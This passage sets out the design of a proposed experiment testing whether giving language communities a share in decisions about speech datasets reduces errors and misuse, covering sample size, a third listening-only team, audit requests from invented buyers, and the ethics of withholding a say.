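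The experiment needs many pairs of teams as well as many posts. With only one language, the team that shared decisions might have fewer errors just because it happened to have an excellent organiser. Even if sharing decisions made no difference, that team would have fewer errors about half the time. But it would have fewer errors in at least nine of ten languages only about 1% of the time, so that result would be hard to attribute to chance.

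Adding a third team in each language could separate the effect of being heard from the effect of having power. The designers would have to read and answer the team's comments but could reject them. If this team's data were as good as that of the team with a majority of votes, careful listening would be enough to reduce errors. The case for giving speakers power would then depend on the other outcomes and on the intrinsic argument.

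Misuse would be the hardest outcome to study. Even if nobody misused any of the ten datasets from the teams that shared decisions, the true rate of misuse could plausibly be as high as 26%. Researchers could learn more by sending requests from invented buyers, such as a firm that wants to monitor phone calls, and counting how many get the data. Whoever manages each dataset would need to agree to the tests in advance, without knowing when they would come. If a team had released its data openly, the invented firm could download it, which would count as a failure to stop the misuse.

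The experiment also has an ethical problem, because it would deliberately give some speakers no say. The funder could ask each language community for permission first and explain the two roles to everyone who joined. But then every community would have a say in whether to make the dataset. The experiment could then show whether a share in the later decisions reduces harm, but not how much harm a community avoids by being able to refuse.
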